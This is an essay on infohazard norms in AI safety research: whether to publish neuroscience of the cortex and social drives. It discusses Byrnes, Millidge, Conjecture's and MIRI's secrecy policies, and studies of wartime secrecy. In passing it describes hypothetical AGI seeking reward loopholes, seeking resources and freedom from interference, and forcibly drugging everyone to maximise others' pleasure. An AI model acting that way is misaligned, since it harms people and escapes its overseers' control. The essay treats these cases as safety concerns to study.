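In 2022 Samuel Nellessen, who had recently co-written an article about people with backgrounds in neuroscience and cognitive science in AI safety, questioned whether safety researchers should study the brain at all. He feared that explaining the brain to an AI audience would advance AI capabilities more than safety, because more people can use the knowledge for capabilities. He named social instincts, motivation and values as especially interesting topics that carry this risk. He said he was deeply unsure about the argument and wanted other people's opinions.

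A reader replied that if AGI will probably be brain-like, safety researchers need to study the subject before mainstream AI researchers realize this. The reader added that someone who discovered a useful design could keep quiet about its uses and do safety work on the assumption that future AI would resemble it.

Nellessen's argument is strongest for drives such as curiosity, where Byrnes's own case is weakest. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a finding reaches 1,000 people who want to make AI more capable and 20 who work on safety. To do as much good as harm, it must be 50 times as useful to each safety researcher as to each of the others. A new finding about curiosity would probably fail that test. A finding about compassion could pass it easily if Byrnes is right that it is almost useless to people who want more capability.

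The two groups also overlap, because only the people who build an AGI can put compassion into it, so a paper on social drives does little good if only safety researchers read it. Byrnes says in his 2026 notes that most of the people and groups he knows to be working towards brain-like AGI either dismiss the idea that it could cause human extinction or think the problem is easily solved. He counts his colleagues at Astera who are trying to build it among them. The safety benefit therefore depends on persuading people who mostly don't see the need.

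Developers might still want better reward functions for commercial reasons, since a product that steals or lies is a problem even for a company that doesn't worry about extinction. This could lead developers to adopt the drives Byrnes wants, but it could also remove a problem that would otherwise have made them stop. Byrnes doubts that a stop would last, because he assumes that once one group has brain-like AGI, many others will have it within a year or two at most, and quite possibly within months. If he is wrong, a partial solution that lets a developer continue could do more harm than no solution.

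A promising safety idea can also encourage new competitors. Byrnes asks his readers not to start their own brain-like AGI projects because they think they would be more careful than everyone else. He says many AGI groups began this way, including OpenAI and Astera, and that the growing number of groups has only made things worse.

### Testing the rule on a compassion circuit

On capability, Byrnes's rule clearly favors publishing. His *Neuroscience of human social instincts* already proposes how a circuit for these instincts might work. Other neuroscientists publish on related circuits. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has identified cells in the mouse hypothalamus that control how isolation makes an animal seek company, and David Anderson's at Caltech has found a circuit in the same region that helps control mating.

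Byrnes's rule assumes that the social instincts can be explained properly without going into the details of the learning algorithm. He thinks there is a small chance that they can't, in which case he would probably publish as much of the explanation as he safely could.

The rule also doesn't cover harms other than speeding up AGI. The reader who asked about publication feared that someone would carelessly copy a published reward function, thinking it was all they needed, and create suffering on an enormous scale. Byrnes expected publication to reduce this risk on balance, though he said that reasonable people could disagree. He thinks future programmers will give AGI motives with some distorted relation to human values whether or not he publishes, and he would rather they had more understanding and control.

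In later notes, Byrnes describes how a careless copy of human drives could go wrong. An AGI that had only the drive he calls Sympathy Reward, which makes other people's pleasure rewarding, might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. He thinks people avoid this partly because of Approval Reward, which makes them proud of respecting other people's wishes. In his theory, the same circuit produces compassion for people the brain regards as friends and pleasure in the suffering of those it regards as enemies, so explaining compassion would also explain most of spite. He would set the circuit permanently to "friend", but he is not sure this would work, because removing a major human emotion might disrupt the way the circuit simulates other people's feelings.

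### Testing it on a curiosity signal

Byrnes's rule would make the brain's reward function safe to publish, but he names curiosity as an exception. The curiosity signal is part of the reward function, but it probably also helps a system become capable. A writer who followed the exception would withhold anything new about curiosity, but could repeat what machine-learning researchers have already published without adding much risk. The hard case is a new finding, such as how a child's brain keeps curiosity from settling on something useless.

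Such a finding might also help safety. In his 2026 notes, Byrnes considers building an AGI that hates being confused and enjoys understanding things. He thinks some people who enjoy understanding come to admire others who share the interest, and then take pride in being honest and clear themselves. He explains his own scrupulous honesty this way, and hopes an AGI could acquire the same trait and help people work out what to do next.

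Byrnes concedes that a dislike of confusion would not make a system safer by itself, because any system that pursues goals will try to avoid confusion. The safety value comes from how the dislike interacts with Approval Reward. A writer could therefore describe that interaction in detail and say little about how the brain detects its own confusion. This would divide the subject more sensibly than the original rule, but it only works if readers can understand the interaction without an explanation of that detection, and Byrnes is still unsure how the interaction works.

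### Testing it on the wiring between the two systems

The rule is hardest to apply to the wiring that carries steering signals to the cortex and the rest of the Learning Subsystem, because it connects the rewards, which Byrnes would publish on, to the places where learning happens, which he would be careful about. He also suspects that the Steering Subsystem helps set up the learning network by sending particular signals to particular parts of it. He lists this among the things general intelligence may need, and describes it in one deliberately vague paragraph.

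Animals offer examples of what such wiring can do. Asterisk reports that a fruit fly has about 20 kinds of neurons that release dopamine, a chemical that often signals reward, and that they connect to different compartments of the fly's centre for learned associations. When a songbird practises alone, its dopamine neurons respond to whether a note came out closer to or further from the song the bird is trying to copy. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals, so it performs the song without changing it. An engineer who understood these arrangements would know more about which parts of a learning system should learn from which signals, and when learning should stop.

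This subject has helped AI developers before. Neuroscientists found that the activity of some dopamine neurons closely resembles the prediction errors in temporal-difference learning, which strengthened the case for that method. According to Asterisk, DeepMind's 2013 program that learned to play Atari games drew partly on dopamine-based learning.

Safety researchers need to understand the same wiring, because a compassion signal that never reached the parts of the brain that make plans would not change what a person did. Byrnes has published his account of Thought Assessors, which connect inborn reactions to learned ideas and depend on this wiring, so he evidently doesn't treat everything on the learning side as too dangerous to discuss. The rule gives no clear answer for a more specific finding, such as which signal trains which region. A writer would have to weigh what the detail adds to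 the published outline against how much a safety researcher could accomplish without it.

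## What silence costs safety research

If withholding ideas about the cortex delays AGI at all, it also hinders safety researchers, because they don't hear the ideas either. How much it hinders them depends on how much of their work requires the details.

### Errors that nobody corrects

Authors who withhold an idea lose the chance to learn from readers that it is wrong or that somebody else had it first, and they seldom have a reason to check for themselves. In *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (2023), Beren Millidge argues that people in AI safety overrate their secret ideas for this reason. Millidge favoured secrecy when he joined the field, but now opposes it in all but exceptional cases. Many times, he writes, people told him they had an idea that might substantially advance AI. When he finally heard it, it was something machine-learning researchers had published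 years earlier, with mixed evidence that it worked.

He blames the effort of checking whether an idea is new. The search can be long and tedious, and people who don't intend to use the idea see little point in it. So they never learn how often their ideas are old, and they come to believe that dangerous ideas are easy to have. Even those who search can get the wrong impression, because researchers rarely publish failures. An apparent gap in the literature may be an obvious idea that several doctoral students tried without success and abandoned.

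Suppose an author has twenty promising ideas about the cortex, and fifteen are already in print. A literature search would leave only five to consider withholding. Without the search, the author may withhold all twenty and avoid safety work that would have drawn on the fifteen published ones.

An author can do that search without telling anyone, so he can avoid this part of the loss by checking. Testing an idea is harder, because he would have to write a program that learns in the way the idea suggests, which is the capability-relevant work he wants to avoid. If Byrnes's comparison with rocket fuel is right, the program might also do nothing impressive even when the idea is correct.

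Millidge argues from his own experience, which may not carry over to theories of the brain. In his reply to this essay, Byrnes set out his policy of waiting for others to publish. He noted that Millidge had worked closer to mainstream AI research, at Conjecture, which, as Byrnes understood it, wanted to lead the field in some AI capabilities. Machine-learning researchers are numerous and quick to test things, so a simple idea that none of them has published has quite possibly been tried and failed. Perhaps a few hundred people try to build algorithms for the cortex, so an idea missing from their literature is more likely to be untried.

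Byrnes also doesn't fit Millidge's description very well. Millidge thinks people claim to have dangerous ideas too often because doing so gains them status. Byrnes said from the start that his ideas might be neither correct nor new, and the subject embarrassed him.

But besides keeping quiet, Byrnes chose not to pursue the ideas, so he never found out whether they were any good. If his chance of being right was one in ten, like that of the amateur in the earlier example, then nine times out of ten he lost nothing by dropping a wrong idea. Still, a wrong idea can survive as an assumption behind an author's other opinions if he never works it out in detail.

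Readers can find and question such assumptions only in ideas they have seen. The reader who questioned Byrnes in 2020 asked how genes could make somebody better at mathematics if the whole cortex runs one algorithm. Byrnes suggested different settings, different wiring, or an inborn drive that makes some people want to think about mathematics. He illustrated the drive with his five-year-old, who had interrupted a dinner conversation to announce that nine times nine is eighty-one. But he admitted that he had no idea how such a drive works and had not thought about how curiosity works in general. Curiosity is now on his list of drives that general intelligence needs.

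### Arguments without their reasons

Byrnes also gives only some of his reasons for some of his public claims. In 2021, for example, he claimed that the cortical algorithm is simple enough for people to understand. He began with the argument that somebody who already has a theory could make, which is that the algorithm works like "blah blah blah" and people can understand it "because I'm a human and I just legibled it". He guessed that Hawkins would argue this way, and added that he would too.

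He was joking, but the blank left out the evidence readers needed to judge whether the theory was simple and whether it was likely to be true. A year earlier he had said that he had no working model of the brain's mechanisms. Readers can't tell whether he had made progress by 2021 or was speaking loosely.

Byrnes then gave some arguments that anyone can check, such as that a single method able to do so many different jobs must rest on general principles. These arguments are the best reply to the complaint about missing reasons, because they don't depend on the withheld ideas. However, they are weaker than a theory would be. They make it likely that a simple algorithm exists, but they don't show how close anyone is to finding it.

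Some of what looks like withheld reasoning about the cortex may be intuition that its author could not fully explain even if he tried. The reader in 2020 had already complained that Byrnes's posts listed candidate answers more often than they explained why those answers were better than the alternatives. The reader had the same complaint about Hawkins, who publishes everything, and about their own thinking.

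The missing reasons mattered more in 2025, when Byrnes argued that brain-like AGI would go from unimpressive to superintelligent very quickly. He had put this forward in *Steve Byrnes's Shortform* as an opinion "stated without justification" and said he hoped to write more, then defended it at length in *Foom & Doom 1*. Herd doubted the claim but did not press for the rest of the argument. "Sharing your reasoning would be an infohazard, so I won't ask," he wrote.

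Herd said the prediction alarmed him and made him think people might do better to reach AGI by adding memory and planning to language models, which he hoped would improve more slowly and give developers time to react. He was adjusting his view on which kind of AGI to prefer, one of the largest questions in AI safety, because of a claim whose full reasoning he had decided not to hear.

Other readers of *Foom and Doom 1* were less patient. One complained that its controversial claims were "justified only by Steven's intuition". This is too harsh, since the essay contains several arguments, but the reader could not judge the unstated ones. Another, who had worked on models of the basal ganglia, had expected language models to differ from people mainly in lacking anything like the regions beneath the cortex, and asked why Byrnes thought the key difference was in the cortical algorithm. A complete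 answer would have to describe what the cortex does that a language model doesn't, which is close to the detail he avoids.

A third reader, who was not a neuroscientist, was happy to defer to one, citing Millidge's opinion that machine learning has already uncovered many of the cortex's secrets. People who can't examine the reasons for a claim tend to judge it by the credentials of whoever makes it, which in this case favoured the researcher who had argued against secrecy.

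Byrnes's guess that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system shows how much can depend on an author's unstated reasons. One reader concluded that, if the guess is right, AI governance is hopeless and researchers must solve the safety problem before anybody invents AGI. Another commenter started from a public estimate that a human brain performs very roughly 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and put the cost of that much computing at about $200,000 in 2025, falling to about $30,000 within five years.

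A fast gaming card performs around 10¹⁴ operations a second, so it would need 3 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 95 years, to do the same 3 × 10²³ operations. If Byrnes means that one card could do the training in about a year, his figure is roughly a hundred times lower than the public one. That difference has to come from his opinions about how the brain computes. But many organizations could afford $200,000, so much of the worry about governance holds even without his unstated reasons.

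Some people think outsiders should give secret reasons almost no weight. One participant in a forum discussion about AI researchers who keep their work private said that, without further evidence, outsiders should assume there is about zero chance that a particular researcher's secrets are enough to produce AGI. Many people in AI claim to have such secrets, but their public achievements fall far short of what the claim would require. Millidge compares the situation to a market where nobody can bet on a price falling, so it stays too high.

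An author's confidence doesn't help outsiders much either. Suppose ten theorists are each sure of a different theory of the cortex, and at most one of the theories can be right. A listener can't tell from one theorist's certainty whether his theory is the right one.

The same participant listed three ways to show that a secret is worth something without revealing it:

1. Demonstrate what it can do.
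2. Let a third party evaluate it in private.
3. Do public work that is impressive in the same way.

A demonstration would not suit Byrnes, because he thinks a brain-like system will be close to superintelligence by the time it does anything impressive. For a private evaluation, he would have to decide whom to trust. He can point to his public work, but most of it is about drives, so it is little evidence of his judgment about cortical algorithms.

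Byrnes doesn't ask people to accept reasons he hasn't stated, and he usually marks where he has left them out. Readers can then set aside the claims that depend on those reasons and judge the rest. This protects them from being misled, but it doesn't help researchers who want to know whether those claims are true.

### Safety questions that may need the detail

The 2020 reader suspected that the cortical algorithm itself keeps people from pursuing goals ruthlessly. If so, developers who copied human drives into a system with a different learning algorithm might get a machine that cared about people but lacked human restraint. Nobody could rule this out without knowing how the cortex learns.

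Byrnes answered by imagining that somebody had already posted the code for brain-like AGI and that everyone was scrambling to make it safe. Besides working on the steering mechanism, he thought people might confine the system, filter its inputs, or control the flow of information between its parts. Confinement and filtering require little knowledge of the algorithm, but controlling the flow between parts requires much more, because an engineer must know what each part sends to the others and what stops working without it.

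In Byrnes's scenario the code is public, so safety researchers would have the details they needed. But if he is right that the last stage before superintelligence would take two years at most, they would have little time for research that nobody had begun. His belief in sudden progress is a reason not to publish, but it also makes the loss of earlier preparation more serious.

The link between steering signals and learned concepts raises a similar difficulty. Byrnes has published his account of how the Thought Assessors learn such links. But how the cortex stores and revises knowledge could affect whether a link to, say, an AGI's concept of its supervisor would be accurate, and whether it would last as the concept changed.

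Herd's case is clearer because he says his theory is indirectly relevant to agents built from language models. Other safety researchers trying to predict how these agents would behave could not use the theory during the years he kept it to himself.

Byrnes's main reply is that safety researchers can do most of their work without the secret parts. He expects brain-like AGI to be unlike any existing program, but he thinks that the features that matter for safety would largely match those of a known family of methods, called actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. Such a system uses its model of the world to plan for reward, and it has one part, the actor, that proposes plans and another, the critic, that judges them. It works as follows:

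1. The actor proposes a plan.
2. The world model predicts what would happen if the system carried it out.
3. The critic estimates how much reward would follow, and the system acts if the estimate compares well with those for other plans.
4. When the reward arrives, the critic corrects its estimate, and the actor becomes more likely to propose plans that turned out better than expected.

The correction in the last step is a more exact version of the points system that Byrnes described in 2020. Leaving aside the discount that most systems apply to later rewards, the sum is:

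Error = reward received + new estimate of future reward − old estimate

If the critic predicted 5 points, and the system has now received 2 with 4 more predicted, the error is +1, and the critic raises its estimate for situations like the earlier one. In Byrnes's version, the Thought Assessors act as the critic and keep many separate estimates instead of one total.

Several of Byrnes's arguments about danger need only this outline. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, he argues that a system that searches for inventive ways to earn its reward will also find loopholes, because no principle separates a clever solution from a loophole. He also discusses instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to seek the same useful things, such as resources or freedom from interference. He traces it to preferences about the distant future, because a system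 with such preferences has time to benefit from the options it secures. He makes both arguments without mentioning the layers of the cortex or how they learn.

Byrnes applies the same approach to a question that seems to require the algorithm: whether people could keep a brain-like AGI safe by inspecting what it has learned. Some people argue that its knowledge would be easier to read than a language model's, but Byrnes thinks this hardly matters. Some of what it learned might be impossible to put into words, like the habits of a charismatic salesperson. There would be millions of items to inspect, and they would keep changing as the system learned. A company that kept pausing its system to check would lose to a less careful competitor.

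But his reply has a weakness. In the same summary he says that the brain runs a "yet-to-be-invented variation" on model-based reinforcement learning, so when he says the variation won't matter for safety, he is making a claim about something that nobody fully understands and that he avoids describing in detail. The arguments about loopholes and distant goals are fairly secure, because they apply to any system that plans for reward. The outline is much less useful for estimating quantities, such as how much experience the system needs, how fast its knowledge changes, or how long its developers would have between a warning and a disaster. It also doesn't address the 2020 reader's suspicion, which concerns whatever is peculiar to the human version.

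### What newcomers and funders can judge

Secrecy also makes a field harder to enter. Millidge argues that research on AI capabilities advances quickly because thousands of people share results and build on them, and that safety researchers, who are fewer, would be hurt most by restricting what they share. He says secrecy in 2012 would have kept out most of the people who have since advanced machine learning. He likewise argues that Einstein, who did his early work as a patent clerk, would have achieved nothing if a few elite professors had kept physics to themselves.

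*Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example from pandemic prevention research, where the reasons for secrecy are better established. It describes a community that depends on the staff of one funder, Open Philanthropy, who are especially cautious about dangerous information. The staff have little time, so newcomers can't learn their reasoning in private conversations or criticize it. Junior members defer to senior ones without fully understanding why, so the community may misjudge the risks.

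Byrnes and Herd don't decide who may enter their field, and Byrnes explains his reasoning about safety at length. A newcomer who wants to study the drives has plenty to read, and the first version of Byrnes's introductory series ended with seven open problems or projects that other people could take up. Marblestone, Chen and Macosko have built on his division of the brain without needing the withheld details.

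Silence leaves newcomers who want to study the cortex worse off, along with anyone who wants them to be careful. Someone who independently reaches an idea that Byrnes withheld in 2020 can't know that he withheld it, and may publish it without considering whether they should. Byrnes has announced the general subject of the ideas he withholds, which gives a little warning, but he can't be more specific without giving the idea away.

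Funders face a different problem, because a researcher who says their best work is secret may have no such work. In the forum discussion about private work, one participant proposed treating these researchers like tenured professors. Funders would support people whose public work showed real insight and let them study dangerous ideas they could not share. Nobody would have to trust opinions or follow instructions that depended on the hidden work. The participant who wanted outsiders to discount secrets did not object to this arrangement.

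Byrnes's position is close to what the proposal describes. Astera already funds him, and his forum profile links to a summary of his research and a sorted list of his writing, so a funder can judge him by his public work. The arrangement fits Herd's earlier career less well. He published detailed models under his own name for years, but readers of those papers would not have known that he thought the unpublished theory was more important.

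### Measured effects of secrecy on research

Millidge and the other critics argue mostly from experience. In two relevant studies, economists measured what happened when governments or wars cut researchers off from results, although neither study concerns voluntary silence.

Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, examined the secrecy orders that the US patent office issued during the Second World War. The office made about 11,200 patent applications secret, roughly one in 25. Inventors under an order could not patent the invention, disclose it without permission, or appeal. Officials lifted nearly all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945, so secrecy might have lasted from a few months for an invention from 1945 to five years for one from 1940.

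Gross tested whether patents that stayed secret longer received fewer citations from later patents, relative to other patents of the same type and year. He used these citations to measure how much later work built on each patent. He could not just compare secret patents with the rest, because officials had picked out the more important inventions for secrecy.

Among firms without a contract from the government's wartime research office, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a citation than those filed in 1940. Gross found no such difference in the sample as a whole or among contractors. Contractors could ask for permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers, which may partly explain their result. The gap came mainly from citations in patents filed three or four years after the secret ones and faded among later patents. Gross therefore thinks secrecy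 prevented a generation of follow-on work but did not cause inventors to forget the ideas permanently.

The orders also changed what firms worked on. Firms that received many of them tended to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small firms and firms without a government contract. The policy does seem to have kept the inventions hidden. New terms from the secret patents became markedly more common in books and other patents only from 1945, and new chemical terms from them were almost absent from the chemical company Du Pont's catalogues in 1944 and 1946, but not from later ones.

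Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, studied a larger break, the First World War, which divided scientists into an Allied camp and a Central one led by Germany. Journals arrived late, organizers cancelled international conferences, and Allied scientists kept boycotting Central scientists after the war. The share of citations to recent research from the other camp fell by about 85%. Citations to the other camp's pre-war research did not fall in the same way, which suggests that scientists had not seen the new work and were not just refusing to cite an enemy.

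Iaria and colleagues compared scientists whose fields had relied on the best research from the other camp, such as American biochemists, with scientists whose fields had relied on research from home, such as American biologists. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Output fell at least twice as much in fields that had relied on the most-cited 1% of foreign research as in those that had relied on the top 3% or 5%. The results held when Iaria and colleagues left out chemists, who did much of the weapons work, and when they allowed for how badly the war affected each country.

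These percentages don't predict how much one person's silence harms safety research. American biochemists lost contact with a country whose scientists had won more than 40% of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry before the war, but a safety researcher who never hears Byrnes's ideas can still read Hawkins, George and O'Reilly. The patents and papers also contained finished work, whereas Byrnes withheld guesses he had not tested.

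Both studies count all lost research as a cost, but Byrnes wants less follow-on work on the cortex. If his silence had the effect that Gross measured, he would consider most of that effect a success. The cost to safety is only the lost work that would have helped make AI safe, and neither study provides a way to estimate it.

The finding about the best research is more likely to apply. If scientists lose most when they lose the top 1% of research, then safety researchers lose almost nothing when someone withholds an ordinary idea, but might lose a lot when the idea is outstanding. An outstanding idea about the cortex would also be the most dangerous to publish, so the more safety researchers would lose from silence, the stronger the reason for it tends to be.

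The patents suggest that late publication recovers a good deal of what secrecy loses, since inventors took up the secret ideas after 1945. But the applications were already finished, so others could use them once the orders ended. Herd's theory is in a similar state, and he could still publish it in full. Byrnes did not develop his ideas, so if he decided they were safe to share, somebody would still have to develop them.

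## Rules for deciding who hears an idea

Byrnes and Herd each decided alone what to withhold. AI safety researchers have also proposed or tried several arrangements for sharing an idea with only some people. These could recover some of the benefits lost by staying silent and guard against an error that people tend to make when each can publish without asking the others.

### The unilateralist's curse

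Bostrom and his Oxford colleagues Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this error in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, a team working on an HIV vaccine accidentally creates a strain that spreads through the air. Most of the team think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one member disagrees and mentions it at a conference. Even if everyone in such a group means well, the outcome depends on whoever is most optimistic about publishing, who is also the most likely to have overestimated the benefits.

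If n people hold the same idea, and each publishes it with probability p independently of the others, the chance that it comes out is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

(1 − p)^n is the chance that all n people who have the idea stay silent. If five people each publish with probability 20%, that chance is 0.8^5, or about 33%. The idea therefore has about a 67% chance of being published, although each person was 80% likely to withhold it. Five is a plausible number for an idea about the cortex, because about 250 people try to run cortical algorithms and only one in fifty of them would need to think of it.

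The simple formula gives everyone the same p, but most people who study the cortex don't share Byrnes's worry. Publishing is their job, so their p is close to 1 once they think an idea is good. The chances still multiply, but with a different p for each person.

| Five people who hold the idea | Chance that it comes out |
|---|---|
| All five publish with probability 5% | 23% |
| All five publish with probability 20% | 67% |
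| Four publish with probability 20%, one with 90% | 96% |
| Four never publish, one publishes with probability 90% | 90% |
| Three never publish, two publish with probability 90% | 99% |

If one person in the group is unconcerned, perfect restraint by the other four lowers the chance that the idea comes out only from 96% to 90%. If two are unconcerned, the others' restraint has almost no effect on whether it comes out. Restraint may still affect when it comes out, which is what Byrnes cares about.

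Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position defer to the group. If five people, each with a 20% chance of favouring publication, took a majority vote, at least three would have to favour it, and the chance of publication would fall from 67% to about 6%. But people can vote only if they know who else has the idea, and an author can hardly ask a whole field without revealing it.

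An author who can't consult others with the same idea can still reason about their silence. The author's decision matters only if everyone else with the idea has kept quiet, perhaps because they judged it too dangerous. This inference is sound in a group that shares the concern but weak among neuroscientists, because a gap in their literature more probably means that nobody has had the idea or that somebody tried it and failed.

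### Asking someone before posting

Under the lightest arrangement, the author shows a draft to a few people and then decides whether to publish it. Byrnes did this with one post in 2020 and said he would welcome a review board. Apparently nobody set one up. In 2022 the AI safety company Conjecture was still looking for outsiders to approve its releases. In 2024 the AI safety researcher Tamsin Leake told readers who wanted to share dangerous research privately that there was no infrastructure for it.

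Such a board would be hard to staff. Safety researchers would take the danger seriously but might not know whether an idea about the cortex was new. Neuroscientists would be more likely to know, but many would see no reason to withhold it, and each one who heard it could publish it. Millidge, the critic of secrecy, also expects any small group of trusted insiders to be overloaded with requests.

Authors with nobody to ask can at least read about information hazards. Nonlinear, an organization that helps start new projects, estimates in *We summarized the top info hazard articles* that reading its summaries and the most important posts takes one to four hours. That would teach an author how to think about the risk, but not whether a particular idea is correct or new.

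### A promise by the listener

Another approach restricts what listeners may repeat. Thane Ruthenis, who also writes about AI safety, proposed such a rule in *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models*. Researchers disagree about what is dangerous, so a listener may see no harm in something told in confidence. If listeners repeat whatever seems harmless, either dangerous ideas will leak or people will stop talking to anyone who disagrees with them. Ruthenis therefore asks listeners to keep the secret even when they think the speaker's fears are absurd.

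The speaker decides who hears an idea, but listeners may still talk about it if they already knew it or later discover it for themselves. Without this exception, a stranger could forbid someone to mention birds by declaring birds dangerous. Telling listeners an idea should make them no more likely to spread it than if they hadn't heard it from the speaker.

One reader objected that the rule seemed to let a third person outside the conversation veto what the other two could say. Ruthenis had not meant that, and the reader restated the rule more precisely: a listener must not pass on an idea before the date they would have learned it without being told. Another reader pointed out that a listener who would have found the idea within a week therefore has to keep it to themselves for only a week.

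The rule's weak point is that listeners have to judge what they would have discovered unaided. Ruthenis admits that hearing an idea may steer somebody's research towards it without their noticing, so that they believe they rediscovered it independently. A specialist would find this judgment especially hard. Herd avoided the problem by declining to ask for the reasoning behind Byrnes's forecast. If he had heard it under this rule, he would have had to separate Byrnes's ideas about the cortex from those he had picked up in O'Reilly's laboratory. But he would also have gained a better basis for his view of which kind of AGI is safer, which is the main benefit of such a rule for researchers who know and trust each other.

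### Conjecture's three levels

An organization can replace personal promises with written rules. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers information that could speed up AGI, and the company thanked Byrnes, among others, for comments on it. The policy has three levels:

- **Secret**: only people on a written list may know.
- **Private**: the members of named groups may know, such as the staff of another safety organization.
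- **Public**: anyone may know, though staff should still use discretion.

The leader of each new project and an "infohazard coordinator" decided its secrecy level together. The coordinator, who had access to every secret, was the chief executive, Connor Leahy. Any employee could ask to make a project secret, and Leahy had to justify a refusal. The company shared secrets internally on a "need to know" basis, so employees were not supposed to learn even how many secret projects there were. Anyone who leaked on purpose would lose their job.

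Conjecture justified the lists with the same arithmetic as the unilateralist's curse. If each of 30 employees has a 99% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all 30 do is 74%. It falls to 21% if each has a 95% chance, and to 4% at 90%. The calculation assumes that leaks are independent and isn't based on records of real leaks, but it shows why trustworthy staff are not enough when everyone knows everything.

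The policy also covers ideas that are already public. Employees were not to reveal that the company used, or was even interested in, a published technique for training networks faster, because that would draw attention to the technique. Byrnes was more relaxed in 2020 and freely discussed published ideas about the cortex.

If asked directly, staff had to admit that they were withholding information and explain why. They were not to volunteer this, and the accompanying advice was to avoid implying that dangerous information existed and to talk about other work. The two instructions are compatible, but outsiders have to guess when to ask. Byrnes's conduct in 2020 happened to fit this rule, since he mentioned his withheld ideas only when a reader raised the subject.

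Readers of a forum copy of Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* found weaknesses in its rules for releasing information. Information classed as "secret" could be moved to the less restrictive "private" level only if everyone on its list agreed, which became harder as more people were added. If ten people each have an independent 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all ten agree is about 35%. Requiring everyone's consent reverses the unilateralist's curse, because the most fearful member decides instead of the most optimistic.

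The project's members also needed a strong majority of trusted outsiders to agree before they could publish private information. Conjecture named Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth as examples of people it might ask, but none of them had yet confirmed. One reader predicted that consulting outsiders would make the process take months instead of days, and suggested fixed deadlines for their answers. The reader also worried that Leahy would have nobody to discuss all the company's secrets with.

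Another reader asked for a follow-up in six months, but noted that an honest one might leak something. Without a follow-up, outsiders can't tell how often the policy prevented a leak or delayed useful work. The policy would also be hard to apply to writers on the brain. Conjecture could dismiss people who broke its rules, but no employer has that control over everyone who studies the cortex. Byrnes and Herd's employer, Astera, promises to share the findings of its neuroscience programme.

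### Closed research at MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, went further than sorting projects into levels. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), its director, Nate Soares, announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Staff would keep results within the institute unless they explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction yet to the fear of misuse, in a field whose researchers routinely post their papers free online.

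Soares explained the fear with two comparisons. Interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors, makes results more reliable but doesn't make computers faster, so publishing similar work would be no cause for worry. Probability theory can't recognize a picture of a cat by itself, but it helped researchers discover methods that can. Soares could not tell in advance which kind of result MIRI would produce, and thought it might take years to find out.

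He also gave a reason that doesn't depend on anyone misusing the work. Researchers who expected to publish tended to avoid ideas whose consequences they had not yet considered. They reported thinking more freely in closed retreats and rooms. Byrnes, by contrast, chose not to pursue his ideas about the cortex. A closed group could avoid one of the main losses of his approach, because its members can finish and test an idea before anyone decides whether to release it. But a finished idea does more damage than a vague one if it leaks.

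Soares anticipated the argument that Herd would make in 2026. He wrote that if deep learning was already about to produce AGI, MIRI's theories were unlikely to affect how soon it arrived, which would weaken the case for secrecy. But his colleagues disagreed about how soon AGI would come, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if it came quickly.

MIRI expected secrecy to weaken its recruitment, reduce feedback from visitors and outside researchers, and make it harder to raise money. Soares still predicted a significant net gain in speed. Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported that the non-public project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", partly because it was moving too slowly. Soares did not know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory.

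The failure of MIRI's secret research is some evidence against the prediction that secrecy would speed the work up. It doesn't prove that secrecy was a mistake, because most attempts to find new foundations for AI would probably fail in public too. Outsiders can't reach a much firmer judgment because MIRI kept the results they would need to examine private.

Secrecy also affected relations between colleagues. In a later forum dispute, a former researcher objected to a rule that staff should not ask one another what they were working on. Someone else suggested that many had preferred to say nothing because that was simpler than keeping track of what they could say. Another participant in a private project connected with MIRI's leaders wanted it to be less private once it had produced actual research directions, so that the team could get feedback on them.

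By 2024 MIRI had moved its priorities from research to policy and public communication. When the forum user Roko asked what the institute was doing, a member of its communications team replied that it still did some research on making AI safe, "though much less than before". In a discussion of its 2025 fundraiser, someone who works for MIRI said that outsiders overestimate how much the closed policy explains. Fear of speeding up AI was the reason for the policy, but not for the lack of complete lists of MIRI's outputs and spending. As with Herd's unfunded theory, ordinary reasons for not publishing can look like restraint to outsiders.

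### Leake's call for general silence

Leake's 2024 proposal leaves little to the author's judgment. She argued that researchers should share nearly all ideas about AI, including most safety research, only in private with trusted safety researchers, or keep them to themselves if they had nobody to trust. Like Nellessen, she thought that more people would use a published idea to build powerful AI than to make it safe. She applied the rule even to small contributions and, because of the attention hazard that Bostrom described, to ideas already in print.

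Her critics worried about the harm to safety research. One wrote that the best people can't do their best thinking in conditions of "paranoid secrecy". Another thought that safety researchers overrate ideas, because developers ignore a claim unless it has strong experimental evidence or a well-known person behind it.

One reader tested the proposal with simple numbers. More than ten times as many people work on making AI more powerful as on making it safe, so if all the safety researchers were equally able and switched to making AI more powerful, that work would speed up by less than 10%. If they stopped publishing and safety research slowed by half as a result, the loss would be much greater. Somebody replied that safety research can have an unusually large effect, and cited the training of language models on people's ratings of their answers, which helped turn the models into popular products.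 The first reader doubted the example but accepted that the conclusion depends on whether such cases are common.

The same calculation suggests that silence is even less useful for the cortex, since only a handful of safety writers work on it, alongside perhaps 250 other people. But the calculation uses averages, so it may not apply to the unusually important idea that Byrnes and Herd worried about.

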